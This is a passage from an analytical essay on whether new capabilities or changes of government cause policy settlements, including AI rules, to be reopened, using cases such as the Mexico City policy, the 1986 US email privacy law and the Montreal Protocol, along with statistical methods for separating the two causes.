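The Mexico City policy has changed so regularly with the party in the White House that it is almost an experiment on the effect of turnover. The Reagan administration announced the policy in 1984, and it bars US aid to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. Lowande and Poznansky recount that Clinton reversed it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama reversed it again, Trump expanded it and Biden eliminated it. Trump brought it back in January 2025.

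Every change of party in the White House since 1984 has brought a reversal of the Mexico City policy on abortion. The one handover within a party, from Ronald Reagan to George H. W. Bush, brought none. During those years pills gave many patients an alternative to surgical abortion, but the policy was still reversed only when the presidency changed parties.

The Mexico City policy is reversed so regularly because the parties have held opposite positions for four decades, a president can act without Congress, and reversing the policy is easy. A reversal also lets a new president show supporters in the first week that the other side has lost. Few settlements meet all these conditions. The parties' positions on AI are much less fixed, as Trump's own reversal on safety reviews suggests. The Mexico City policy therefore shows that turnover can repeatedly reopen a settlement without any change in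 technology, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere.

### What the studies leave out

Someone who favours the capability view could object to all these numbers because the researchers hardly ever measured technical change. Lewis controlled for unemployment, war, the number of new agencies and the party in power, among other things. Lowande and Poznansky controlled for inflation, wartime and election years. Ragusa used public opinion and polarisation. None of them recorded whether the technical assumptions behind a policy still held.

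Leaving technology out probably doesn't badly distort the studies' estimates of the effect of turnover, because elections follow a calendar and there is no particular reason for inventions to cluster under hostile presidents. But it does mean that the studies can show that turnover matters, but not that it matters more than capability.

Lewis's figures suggest that the president's party accounts for roughly a quarter of agency terminations. A president from the other party was in office for about 46% of the years that the agencies Lewis studied existed, and the termination rate in those years was 1.67 times as high. If the ordinary rate would produce 100 terminations, the actual number is 54 + (46 × 1.67), or about 131, so the president's party accounts for 31 of every 131. Counting changes in Congress would raise that share. Many terminations would still need another cause, such as war,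 which raised the rate to about two and a half times its peacetime level. Technical change could account for a large part of the remainder or almost none of it.

The record on executive orders fits the turnover view less well. Lowande and Poznansky note that presidents of the same party as the signer carried out most revocations, and that the signer carried out 29% of them. Defenders of the view can answer that a same-party successor is still a new president, and that many such revocations are routine cleanup. The first answer doesn't explain the 29%, because the president hadn't changed. Those presidents may have been responding to new facts or just doing routine cleanup, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

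Learning is another rival explanation. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, modelled politicians who end an agency only after finding out how it performs, and tested the model on US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. If politicians need time to learn, the termination rate shouldn't simply fall as agencies get older, and it doesn't. Ragusa's ten-year peak for laws fits this account, but it also fits the turnover view, because ten years is often long enough for the opposition to win. The way the rate changes with age is therefore not enough on its own to show which explanation is right.

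Lewis describes a case in which it is doubtful that turnover was the trigger. In 1950 and 1951 congressional investigators exposed a scandal over loans from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender. Both parties agreed that something was wrong with its lending, but the Democrats, who were in power, wanted to reorganise it and the Republicans wanted to abolish it. Lewis takes this to mean that people judge failure through their politics, and he is right about the remedies. But both parties wanted to reopen the arrangement before any election had changed who was in charge, so party affiliation explains which changes they wanted much better than it explains why they wanted change.

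No study appears to include both technical change and political turnover in one model of how long policies last. *How long do policy changes matter?*, a post about the lasting effects of referendums, comes closest, with a check that excludes policies that had arguably become obsolete. The estimated effect of passing a referendum was larger in that check, because governments often repeal obsolete policies. So changes in the outside world do lead to some repeals. But a policy can become obsolete for reasons unrelated to technology, and the check doesn't compare obsolescence with turnover.

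A study that measured both causes would still be hard to apply to AI. Each cause's measured contribution depends on how much that cause varied in the cases studied. If a technology barely changed over thirty years while governments changed several times, turnover will explain most of the reopenings. In contrast, AI developers release more capable models every few months, while presidents serve for four or eight years.

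## The case that institutions decide what is reopened

On a third view, new capabilities and new governments both put pressure on a settlement, but the way an institution makes decisions determines whether the settlement is reopened. It matters who can raise the subject, how many others must then agree, and whether anyone is required to review it. This view tries to explain why California's courts had blood tests for decades before the state allowed them under its paternity rule, and why presidents have left about three-quarters of executive orders unrevoked when they could have revoked them with a signature.

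If institutions decide what is reopened, two settlements under similar pressure should fare differently when the institutions around them differ. Some of the most useful comparisons are between provisions of the same law or treaty.

### Brief windows and long silences

In the late 1970s John Kingdon, an American political scientist, conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to find out why officials suddenly take up a subject they have ignored for years. He concluded in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and politics develop mostly separately. Officials may notice a problem while specialists are refining unrelated proposals, and elections and the public mood change largely independently of both. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who use his framework today, describe a *policy window* as an often brief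 chance to bring the three together.

In Kingdon's account, advances in capability usually count as a problem, and changes of government count as politics. Advances in capability can also make a proposal workable, as when cheap software lets inspectors check what they used to take on trust. Kingdon thought a new administration was the most obvious window for policy change, so he concedes a good deal to the view that changes of government reopen settlements. But a new administration may do nothing if it has no worked-out proposal. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that proposals often have to exist before attention arrives, because attention tends to move on before anyone can develop one from scratch. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them.

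The account fits almost any outcome after the fact, because the only sign that the three came together is that the law changed. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made a claim that is easier to test. They found that policy on subjects such as pesticides and smoking stayed much the same for long periods and then changed abruptly, a pattern they called *punctuated equilibrium*. Officials can attend to only a few subjects at once, and changing a policy takes the agreement of many people, so small pressures don't change policy until enough of them build up.

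Budgets offer a way to check this. If governments responded to each year's events in proportion, yearly changes in spending would roughly follow a bell curve. In real budgets, tiny changes are far more common than in a bell curve, and very large changes are also more common. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports this pattern in many Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential.

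The pattern shows that policy moves in jumps, but not what causes them. Segal and Baumgartner (2024), in *How budgets change*, note that nearly all earlier tests pooled the annual changes and so ignored their order. Shuffling the years would give the same result, so these tests can't show whether pressure had been building before a jump.

### Drift

Jacob Hacker, a political scientist at Yale, argued that leaving a rule alone can change its effect as much as rewriting it. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), he examined American social programmes that conservatives had mostly failed to cut. Jobs became less secure and employers pulled back from health insurance, so laws written for an earlier labour market gave families less and less protection. Hacker called this *drift*. It can be deliberate, because a group that likes the new effect only has to stop others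 from updating the rule, and in the United States blocking a law is much easier than passing one.

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen put drift into a broader theory in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010). They agree with Hacker that drift happens where opponents can block formal change, but disagree about how much latitude it requires in the officials who apply the rule. Hacker expects drift where officials have little latitude, since officials with more would adapt the old rule to new uses, which he calls *conversion*. Mahoney and Thelen expect drift where officials have a lot of latitude, since they can then let enforcement slip as circumstances change. For an AI rule, Hacker's account suggests giving the regulator discretion, while theirs suggests being careful with it.

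### An email law from 1986

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 is a very clear case of drift. According to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), its drafters wrote it for people who dialled up a server and downloaded their messages to a home computer. A message still on the server after six months looked abandoned. The Act therefore required a warrant, based on probable cause, for an unopened email up to 180 days old. For older messages, investigators could use a subpoena or a court order that is easier to get than a warrant.

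Then storage became so cheap that people stopped deleting things, which left years of private correspondence exposed under the same wording. According to Brookings, Congress had expected the Act to last a decade or perhaps two before it needed updating. By 2013 even the Justice Department, whose investigators benefited from the 180-day line, had told Congress that there was "no principled basis" for it. Testifying for Google, Salgado reminded the House of this concession in *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* (2015).

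A court acted before Congress did. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee held that the Act violated the Fourth Amendment to the extent that it let the government obtain the contents of emails without a warrant. The ruling bound only those four states. However, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, told the House that by 2016 the FBI and the major email providers generally required warrants as a matter of policy. So practice changed across the country without a change to the statute. This looks more like Hacker's conversion than drift, even though the rule seemed to leave little room for conversion.

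Courts are slow, though. According to Brookings, the Supreme Court's ruling on a police search with a thermal imager came more than nine years after the search, and a case about mobile phone location records took more than seven years. In 2026 the Court took up a case about a warrant that police had obtained in 2019 for data on every phone near a crime scene. By the time the case reached the Court, the provider had changed its service and could no longer answer such warrants in the same way.

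Congress came close to changing the rule. On 27 April 2016 the House voted 419–0 for the Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for old emails too (Shackford, 2016, *House Passes Bill Requiring Search Warrants to Access Your Old Emails*). Two weeks earlier Fortune (2016) had called the bill likely to become law. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2017), it stalled in the Senate over amendments that its supporters wouldn't accept. Prosecutors had also lobbied for changes. The *ECPA Policy Statement* of NAAUSA, an association of federal prosecutors, objects mainly to the bill's new duties to notify people and to its lack of exceptions. The House passed the bill again in February 2017, but it died in the Senate again.

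The latest attempt, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Email Privacy Act* (2026), would delete the words about 180 days. A Democrat and a Republican introduced it on 22 May 2026, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. At the end of August, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *Email Privacy Act*, still listed the Senate version only as introduced. The 180-day line therefore remains in the statute after forty years.

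During those years the presidency changed party six times and email changed greatly. Members of Congress have introduced bills to update the Act in every Congress for the past 15 years. If proposals count as reopening, this settlement has been open almost continuously, but Congress has never changed the 180-day line.

The institutional view doesn't fully explain this, because Congress did amend the same Act in 2018. Two years earlier, an appeals court had ruled that a US warrant could not reach emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Congress responded with the CLOUD Act, which lets investigators demand data wherever a provider keeps it, and passed it as part of a large spending bill. An amendment had to get past the same chambers and the same vetoes both times. But the Microsoft ruling had taken away investigators' access to data stored abroad, while *Warshak* had already given email users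 most of what they wanted. Motive probably explains the difference better than procedure does, although having a spending bill to attach the Act to helped.

### Agreements with an end date

Because legislatures can leave outdated rules in place for so long, drafters may prefer to build revision into the settlement. Governments routinely do this in treaties. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models two states that expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how the gains will be divided. They can sign a long-term agreement, or a short one that they renegotiate after seeing how it works.

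An invented example shows why a short agreement can be better. Suppose an agreement between two states produces gains of 100 in each of two periods, and each state thinks it equally likely that it will get 80 or 20. Both dislike risk, so each values a share at its square root. An even split would be worth √50, or 7.07, to each state, while the gamble is worth the average of √80 and √20, or 6.71. If they renegotiate after the first period and split the second period's gains evenly, each is better off by 0.36, so renegotiating is worthwhile if the talks cost less than that. If the possible shares were 100 and 0, the gamble would be worth only 5, and each state would be better off by 2.07.

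So the more uncertain the gains, the stronger the case for a short agreement. But if the states can't tell whether the agreement or a bad harvest caused their losses, they learn little from the first period and have less reason to renegotiate.

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested the theory on a random sample of agreements in economics, the environment, human rights and security. States were more likely to set an end date when they faced more uncertainty or were more averse to risk, and less likely when doing so was burdensome. Koremenos (2009), in the working paper *The Continent of International Law*, describes an earlier version of the dataset, with 145 agreements. Coders judged that 66% of these faced serious uncertainty about outside events or about how the agreement would work, ranging from 80% in economics to 43% in human rights. Her 2016 book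 of the same name reports that over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have an end date.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries' capacity to grow coffee was rising quickly. They could agree because the deal would expire. Koremenos (2019) recounts in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that governments reset the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and that Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. She uses the case to criticise researchers who apply survival analysis to treaties and count every expiry as a death. Although the coffee agreements kept expiring, the cooperation lasted about 25 years.

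This work explains why governments write end dates into agreements, but it is less helpful on what reopens them. In the 2001 model, each state's preferences and bargaining power stay the same, so the model cannot include a change of government.

### How often regulators look again

Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told federal agencies to re-examine their existing rules, but only Bush's effort left a public record of what the agencies did. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for programmes that had practised *planned adaptation*, in which officials commit in advance to reconsidering a policy and also gather new evidence for the review.

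The researchers found 32 candidate programmes. Nineteen were run by agencies for the environment, health and safety, four by agencies in other fields, and nine covered the whole government. Over half failed a basic check of whether the programme had happened and had changed any substantive rules. Six of the failures were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept any of them. Some other agencies had changed rules without learning anything new about the rules' effects. The road safety agency published a series of studies of its old rules, but its staff could not recall anyone using the studies to revise them.

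Five programmes survived, dealing with air pollution, aviation safety, prescription drugs, and human and animal nutrition. In all five, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided on the rule. Wherever McCray and colleagues found planned adaptation, outsiders, usually Congress, had imposed it. Agencies disliked it, and so did many of the companies and campaigners who complain about bad rules. The researchers guess that companies would rather have a poor rule than a changing one.

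The search was informal and confined to the United States, so five out of 32 is not a success rate. But it suggests that a review clause alone is weak protection against drift.

The best case was air pollution, where the Environmental Protection Agency has had to review its limits every five years since 1980. It often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it finished reviews for all six pollutants covered, tightening some limits and relaxing others. It also changed which airborne particles it measured, from visible soot to particles under 10 micrometres across and then to those under 2.5, because research had linked the smaller ones more strongly to disease.

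### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments must agree on an amendment to add a new chemical, and the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. They can use a simpler procedure, called an *adjustment*, to speed up cuts in a chemical already listed.

Any country can propose an adjustment, and the treaty's secretariat must circulate it at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the countries try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the rest. Six months after the formal notice is sent, the adjustment binds every member, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. To inform these decisions, expert panels assess the science, the economics and the available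 substitutes at least every four years.

The original text of the Montreal Protocol required richer countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. By then there was new evidence, as scientists had tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, and a change in capability, as manufacturers had found substitutes sooner than many people expected. A change of governing party is a poor explanation for American support, since a Republican administration signed the treaty and its Republican successor accepted both adjustments.

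The other procedure, amendment, requires ratification. In 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. The Obama administration negotiated it, but President Trump never sent it to the Senate in his first term, and the United States joined only in 2022, under President Biden. So an election could delay an amendment, whereas adjustments took effect without waiting for any one government. The comparison is imperfect, because American parties disagree about climate far more than they did about ozone.

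### Satellite pictures and what others sell

The Montreal procedure still needs a meeting and a decision. A rule can instead refer to the state of the technology rather than a fixed number. The United States licenses private companies that photograph the Earth from space, and in May 2020 the Commerce Department issued rules that classify these companies' satellites by what competitors can already do.

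| Who already offers substantially the same data | What the US company faces |
| --- | --- |
| A source outside the US licensing system, such as a foreign company | Only the basic conditions that the law requires |
| Only other US-licensed companies | Also a duty to limit its operations if the government orders it, for example in a crisis |
| Nobody | The same duty, and possibly extra temporary restrictions for national security |

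As foreign satellites improve, an American one can move up the table to lighter conditions without a new rule. The temporary restrictions also run out, generally after three years at most. The first Trump administration wrote the rules, and in 2023 the Biden administration removed 39 of these restrictions from existing licences, so the mechanism worked across a change of party. A compute threshold has no such feature, and somebody has to rewrite it. (The EU's Code of Practice for AI, which officials can update without amending the law behind it, is another way round the problem.)

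But someone still has to decide what counts as available. An older American law bars US companies from selling satellite images of Israel that are sharper than those on sale elsewhere. Officials kept the limit at two metres for years after a French company began selling much sharper images, and reduced it to 40 centimetres only in 2020. The rule was tied to the market but still fell behind it, because the limit couldn't change until officials made a new finding, and they were slow to make one.

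Tying a rule to availability also determines in advance that restrictions will loosen as competitors catch up, even if what becomes widely available is dangerous. That may be acceptable for photographs, since an American ban achieves little once a French company sells the same picture. It would be a strange way to regulate a model that can help people build weapons, because the restrictions would loosen as the danger spread.

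### A date for opponents too

Opponents of a settlement with a review clause know when they will next have a chance to change it, and can prepare. The objection is that a clause meant to allow revision in light of new knowledge also allows revision for political reasons. Nobody seems to have counted partisan reversals to see whether settlements with review clauses suffer more of them than those without, but several cases are relevant.

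Koremenos used the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as her main example of governments learning from experience. The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date, and *Networked Nonproliferation* shows that American officials hoped regular reviews would satisfy countries that objected to a permanent treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* explains that the final text instead required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. At the conference, many developing countries were unhappy about slow progress on disarmament and wary of giving up their leverage. The treaty still became permanent, which *A subtle call to greatness* attributes to the US delegation outmanoeuvring its opponents. Governments may well have learned that the treaty was useful, but power also shaped their decision when it came up for extension.

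Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, like the 1986 email law, concerns access to messages held by American providers, in this case messages of foreigners abroad. Unlike the email law, it expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has to do every few years and last did in 2024, according to *Decoding 702*, a guide from the digital rights group EFF. The expiry date has made Congress revisit Section 702 repeatedly, while the 180-day rule went unchanged.

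Section 702's expiry date hasn't made Congress agree. Guariglia (2026), in *The 702 Ultimatum*, describes months of short postponements, and on 12 June 2026 the authority lapsed. Surveillance continued because a court had approved a year's collection in March, which must have made the deadline somewhat less urgent. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill. The main dispute is an old one about whether agents need a warrant to search Americans' messages. Opponents also used the deadline to raise newer grievances. Three days before the lapse, a Techdirt post cited Trump's choice of an acting intelligence director as a reason for reform.

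Politics has affected the EPA's limit on fine particles, which falls under the best review programme McCray and colleagues found. In December 2020 Trump's EPA completed a scheduled review and kept the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Biden's EPA announced six months later that it would reconsider, and in 2024 it lowered the limit to 9. In 2025 Trump's second administration asked a court to strike down the lower limit. The direction followed the party in power each time, but only the first decision came from the regular five-year review. A new government doesn't need a review clause to reopen a rule if the agency can reopen it at any time. A clause would make more difference to a statute like the 1986 Act, which almost everyone agrees is out of date but nobody has to revisit.

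## How to tell the two causes apart

Changes of government probably caused the reversals over the EPA's limit on fine particles. But research on air pollution continued throughout those years, and Biden's officials could have tightened the limit because of new findings. The order of events fits both explanations, so we need evidence that we would expect to find under only one of them.

### Hoops and smoking guns

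Political scientists call the search for such evidence within a single case *process tracing*. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) teaches it with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse has vanished and its trainer is dead. The prime suspect, Simpson, is an outsider who had been lurking around the stable. But someone had drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in his curry, and Simpson is ruled out because only a member of the trainer's household could have put it there.

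Collier calls this a *hoop test*. An explanation must pass it to remain possible, but passing doesn't show that the explanation is true. Simpson, for example, carried a possible murder weapon but was innocent. Passing a *smoking-gun test* is nearly sufficient to establish an explanation, while failing one does little to weaken it, because the police rarely catch a murderer holding the gun. Weaker clues, which Collier calls *straws in the wind*, make an explanation only slightly more or less likely.

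If a new model led an official to reopen an AI rule, she must have known about the model, or at least expected it, before deciding. The explanation fails if she drafted the change before she knew about the model or expected it. A private memo from before the decision, in which she writes that the model has made the rule useless, would be nearly conclusive evidence for the explanation. A press release that mentions rapid progress is weak evidence, since officials write such things whatever their reasons.

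Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, uses probabilities instead of the terms "necessary" and "sufficient", which he considers too categorical because no evidence makes an explanation certain. In his example, an explanation starts out 40% likely, and a piece of evidence would turn up 20% of the time if the explanation is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Out of 100 such cases, the evidence would appear in 8 of the 40 true ones and 3 of the 60 false ones. Finding it raises the probability to 8/11, or 73%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 36%. For a hoop test, suppose the evidence turns up 95% of the time if the explanation is true and 80% if it is false. Finding it then raises the probability from 40% to just 44%, but not finding it lowers the probability to 14%.

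People can disagree widely about these strengths. In *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) imagine a researcher with twelve observations, nine of which favour her explanation, including one smoking gun. With the strengths she chooses, the evidence is 156,250 times as probable under her explanation as under the rival. A more cautious colleague gets a ratio of about 15 from the same observations. López and colleagues suggest relying on the count of nine against three, which both researchers accept. Their method gives a ratio of about 21 if it treats both explanations alike, and about 2.7 on the assumptions most generous to the rival.

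Counting pieces of evidence can mislead in AI policy, because twenty news stories may all rest on one White House briefing. Bennett points out that evidence that depends wholly on other evidence adds nothing to it. Rival explanations can also both be true, a point Collier credits to the political scientist Sherry Zaks in a 2019 addendum. For example, a memo showing that an advance in capability mattered isn't evidence that a change of government didn't.

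### Five tests

The *same-government test* checks whether the officials who made or defended a settlement reversed it themselves. If they did, turnover was not the cause. This is a hoop test for the turnover explanation, because turnover can explain a reversal only if someone new took power first. A change of government before the reversal proves little, since the old government might have been about to reopen the settlement anyway.

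A reversal by the same government does not show that capability was responsible either. In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the operating lives of Germany's nuclear power plants. Three days after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, she suspended the extension, according to the German broadcaster DW, and that summer parliament voted to phase out nuclear power by the end of 2022. The same government was in office and the reactors' capabilities had not changed, but the accident had changed what people thought of the risk. An election was also coming in the state of Baden-Württemberg, where Merkel's ally soon lost to the Greens. Finding the same government in office rules out a past change of government as the cause, but not fear of a future one.

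Politicians can even win votes by acting out of character. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, model a government that knows more than voters about the state of the world but can't fully convince them, because they are unsure of its ideology. Voters have reason to trust a hawk's call for peace more than a dove's, because the hawk probably has information that favors peace. Under some conditions, the more atypical a governing party's proposal is, the better its electoral prospects. So a president known for opposing AI rules might restore one both because the facts had changed and because doing so was popular, and the same-government test can't separate the two reasons.

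Another test is to compare countries. Elections fall on different dates in different countries, but news of a powerful model reaches all of them at about the same time. Suppose ten countries reopen their AI rules within a year of one release. If about a fifth of governments are new in any given year, only about two of the ten would be new, so turnover can't be the common cause. (American states are less useful here, since most of them elect governors in the same November.) The main weakness of this test is that countries may copy each other. If the other nine copied the first, there is only one independent decision to explain. Differences in how countries respond to the same event are also informative. After Fukushima, Germany gave up nuclear power while Britain changed almost nothing, so the accident can't explain the German decision on its own.

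If capability is the cause, bigger jumps in capability should generally bring bigger changes to the settlements. To check this, a researcher has to measure the jumps before looking at what governments did, or else any jump that preceded a large reform will start to look large. If bigger jumps don't bring bigger changes, that is only weak evidence against capability as the cause, because a modest new model might set off a reform after several bigger ones had built up pressure for it. Finding the expected pattern isn't conclusive either, because big jumps get more press coverage and officials may be reacting to the coverage.

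The wording of the revised rule is also evidence. Suppose a legislature revises a compute limit of 10^26 operations after two years. A new limit near 3 × 10^24 would suggest that someone had adjusted the old one for sixfold yearly gains in efficiency. If the legislature instead adopts a paragraph from the governing party's manifesto, written before the models in question existed, the party's programme explains the text much better than advances in capability do. But the wording is mostly evidence about the direction of the revision, as the hypothetical X-ray law illustrates, and a partisan text is weak evidence about what triggered it.

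Whether a policy survives the next change of government can also help identify the cause. If it flips each time the other party takes office, as the Mexico City policy on abortion has, turnover is almost certainly driving the changes. If opponents of a policy take office and leave it in place, they may have accepted the reasons for it, but they may also have lacked the votes for repeal or kept it because companies had already paid to comply. The test therefore works best on settlements that are easy to undo, such as executive orders. It can also take years. Nobody can apply it to Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models until another party holds the presidency, which no election can bring about before January 2029.

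### A model of the reopening rate

These tests help to explain particular reopenings. To compare the two causes across many settlements, researchers need the *reopening rate*, the number of reopenings per settlement per year, which they also call the hazard. A simple model of it is:

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(aC + bP + cCP)

Here t is the settlement's age and h(t) is its reopening rate at that age. The baseline, h0(t), is the rate in a year with neither a capability jump nor turnover, so it reflects all other causes, such as court rulings, accidents and scheduled reviews. C is 1 in a year with a capability jump and 0 otherwise, and P is defined the same way for turnover. A jump alone multiplies the baseline by e^a, and turnover alone multiplies it by e^b. CP equals 1 only when both happen, so c measures how far their combined effect departs from the product of their separate effects. The model covers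 whether and when officials reopen a settlement, but not the direction in which they change it.

The following example uses invented numbers. Capability jumps occur in 60% of years and changes of government in 15%, independently of each other. The baseline chance of reopening stays at 4% regardless of the settlement's age. A settlement-year is one settlement in force for one year.

| Kind of year (invented example) | Share of years | Reopening rate | Reopenings per 100 settlement-years |
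| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither cause | 34% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Capability jump only | 51% | 12% | 6.1 |
| Turnover only | 6% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Both | 9% | 40% | 3.6 |
| All years | 100% | | 12.3 |

A jump alone triples the rate, so a is ln 3, or 1.10. Turnover alone multiplies it by five, so b is ln 5, or 1.61. If c were zero, a year with both would have a rate of 4% × 3 × 5, or 60%. The actual rate is 40%, so c is ln(40/60), or about −0.41.

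In percentage points, the two causes do more together than the sum of their separate effects. A jump alone adds 8 points and turnover alone adds 16, which would bring the rate to 28% if the effects simply added up, but the rate with both is 40%. So the result above does not show that the causes get in each other's way. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, warns more generally that even the direction of an interaction can depend on the scale. A researcher who reports c should therefore print the four rates too.

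### Two meanings of "dominates"

Without capability jumps, the invented example would have (0.85 × 4) + (0.15 × 20) = 6.4 reopenings per 100 settlement-years. Without turnover, it would have (0.4 × 4) + (0.6 × 12) = 8.8. So removing the jumps would prevent about 5.9 of the 12.3 reopenings, and removing turnover would prevent about 3.5.

A change of government raises the risk of reopening more in a year when it happens, but capability change accounts for more reopenings because jumps in capability happen four times as often. People who accept every number in the table could therefore still disagree about which cause dominates if they use different measures.

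The same pattern appears in real medical data. *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* (Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke, 2009) examined cardiovascular disease in 2,217 Americans aged 40 or over. After adjusting for other risks, diabetes multiplied the odds of disease by 1.9 and smoking by 1.7. But 52% of these people had smoked and only 16% had diabetes, so smoking accounted for about 11% of the disease and diabetes for about 5%.

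A cause's share of reopenings depends partly on how often each cause occurs. If turnover in the invented example happened in 30% of years instead of 15%, the two causes would account for equal numbers of reopenings, and if it happened more often than that, it would account for more than jumps would. Halving the frequency of jumps instead would also make the numbers equal, even if officials responded to each jump in the same way.

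The shares can also overlap. Removing both causes would prevent 8.3 reopenings, but the separate figures of 5.9 and 3.5 add up to 9.4 because each includes the extra reopenings that occur only when the causes coincide. In the health survey, the simplest method attributed 260% of the disease to seven risk factors. Rückinger and colleagues prefer to remove the factors in every possible order and average the results. In the invented example, this method attributes 5.3 reopenings to capability and 2.9 to turnover, and leaves 4 that would have happened anyway.

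The effect of capability jumps is harder still to measure if one happens every year, because researchers then have no years without one for comparison. AI may be close to that point. Researchers could instead count a jump only when a new ability undermines a premise of the particular settlement. A model good at hacking would then count for a rule on security testing but not for one on AI-generated pictures. This takes judgement, and researchers who already know which rules officials reopened will be tempted to decide that those rules' premises were undermined.

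### Ways to go wrong

Officials respond to what they think a system can do, and they may overrate a polished demonstration or hear about a real advance a year late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a capability's demonstration, its deployment and its effects on society may come at different times. A researcher who chooses among these three dates after the fact will probably find one that falls shortly before the reopening. It is safer to decide in advance which kind of date to use, and to record separately when officials learned of the capability. If officials reopened a rule because of an ability that turned out not to exist, their mistaken belief caused the reopening rather than a change in capability.

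Technology can also influence elections. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over AI data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia campaigned on hard-line stances on data centres. If these winners reopen AI settlements, this will appear in the model as an effect of turnover, even though the AI boom may have helped put them in office.

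It is unclear how much AI affected the midterm results. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI "boosters", but that means little without knowing how common boosters were among the Republicans who kept their seats. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes a Republican pollster who found that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote. Yet the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. These results are compatible, because people may vote against a data centre in a local contest and still choose a senator for other reasons. Voters also complained about electricity bills and water, so the local results reflect dislike of data centres as much as any view of what AI can do.

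When one cause affects the other, there may be no single correct way to measure how much each contributed. The statistician Ulrike Grömping notes that relative importance has a simple and unique answer if the causes are uncorrelated, which they seldom are outside experiments. Political scientists faced this problem when they tried to work out whether socioeconomic conditions or politics mattered more for public policy. *The Relative Importance of Socioeconomic and Political Variables for Public Policy*, a 1977 article, argues that ordinary regression can't generally answer the question. It recommends path analysis, in which researchers specify which variables affect which others and then estimate each route. For AI, that would mean reporting the effect of capability twice, with and without its indirect effect through elections.

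Officials' stated reasons may also be pretexts. A government that always wanted to scrap a rule can say that new models have made it obsolete, and this may be true. The best check is whether the same people proposed the same change before the models appeared. Conversely, a new minister who reopens a rule because it no longer works may blame the previous government's incompetence instead.

The choice of cases can mislead researchers more than any of this. People remember a reversal that came the week after a famous model launch, or on a president's first day, because the story is memorable. A set of famous cases therefore includes too many with one obvious cause and too few routine committee amendments. Researchers can avoid this by listing settlements as officials adopt them and following every one, including those that officials leave in place.

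Leaving out the settlements that officials keep can make a weak cause look strong. In the invented example, 79% of reopenings happen in a year with a capability jump. Someone who had collected only reopenings could miss that 60% of all years have a jump, so about 60% of reopenings would fall in such years even if capability had no effect.

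## Computer exports, encryption and embryo research: limits overtaken by technique

The United States once limited the speed of the computers its companies could sell to Russia or China, and the length of the secret keys their software could use abroad. British law limits how long a scientist may keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory. All three are numerical limits that people became able to reach or pass. This makes them a biased sample, which can show how capability change reopens a settlement but not how often it does.

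### Supercomputers for Russia and China

A fast computer can help a country improve its nuclear weapons without test explosions, so the US government required a licence to sell one to certain countries. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) gives the method, which counts the operations each processor can do in a second, reduces that count if the processor works on numbers shorter than 64 bits, and combines the processors' scores. For example, a processor that does 300 million 32-bit operations a second scores 200 MTOPS, because a 32-bit operation counts as two-thirds of a 64-bit one.

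The president could raise the limits by regulation. The table combines figures from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) with those in official notices such as the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). From 1996, the limits shown are for "Tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel.

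| Date | President | New limit, in MTOPS unless stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
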